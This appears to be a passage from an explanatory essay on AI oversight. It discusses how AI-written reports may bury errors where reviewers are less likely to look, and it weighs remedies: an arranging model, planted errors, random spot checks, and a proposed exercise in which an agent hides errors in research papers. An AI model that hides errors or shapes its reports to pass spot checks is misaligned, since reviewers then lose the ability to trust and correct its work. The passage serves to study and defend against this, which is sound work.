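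A second model that arranges the report may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, especially if both learned from the same ratings. If the arranging model is rewarded when the engineer approves the report, it also has the same incentive as the writing model. A developer could instead plant errors in reports and reward the arranging model when reviewers find them. This would encourage it to put doubtful claims where people will see them, though it might learn to expose only the kinds of errors the developer thinks to plant.

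Random spot checks work regardless of a report's layout. If a report's four errors all come after the tenth claim, an engineer who checks three of the last 30 claims at random has a 36% chance of finding at least one error. If her verdicts are used to train the model, random selection removes most of the reward for making errors late in the report, because a wrong claim is equally likely to be checked wherever it appears.

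Krishna and colleagues' results for random halves of summaries somewhat support random sampling, but the systems they ranked had no chance to adapt to it. Random sampling also determines only which parts a reviewer checks. Wen and colleagues warn that a convincing wrong answer can fool developers who spot-check a model's outputs, so each spot check must compare the output with the source.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could compare these remedies. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. If some reviewers saw the agent's own layout, others a fixed template and others a random selection of claims, differences in the share of errors each group found would show how much structure affects reviewers' ability to find errors.
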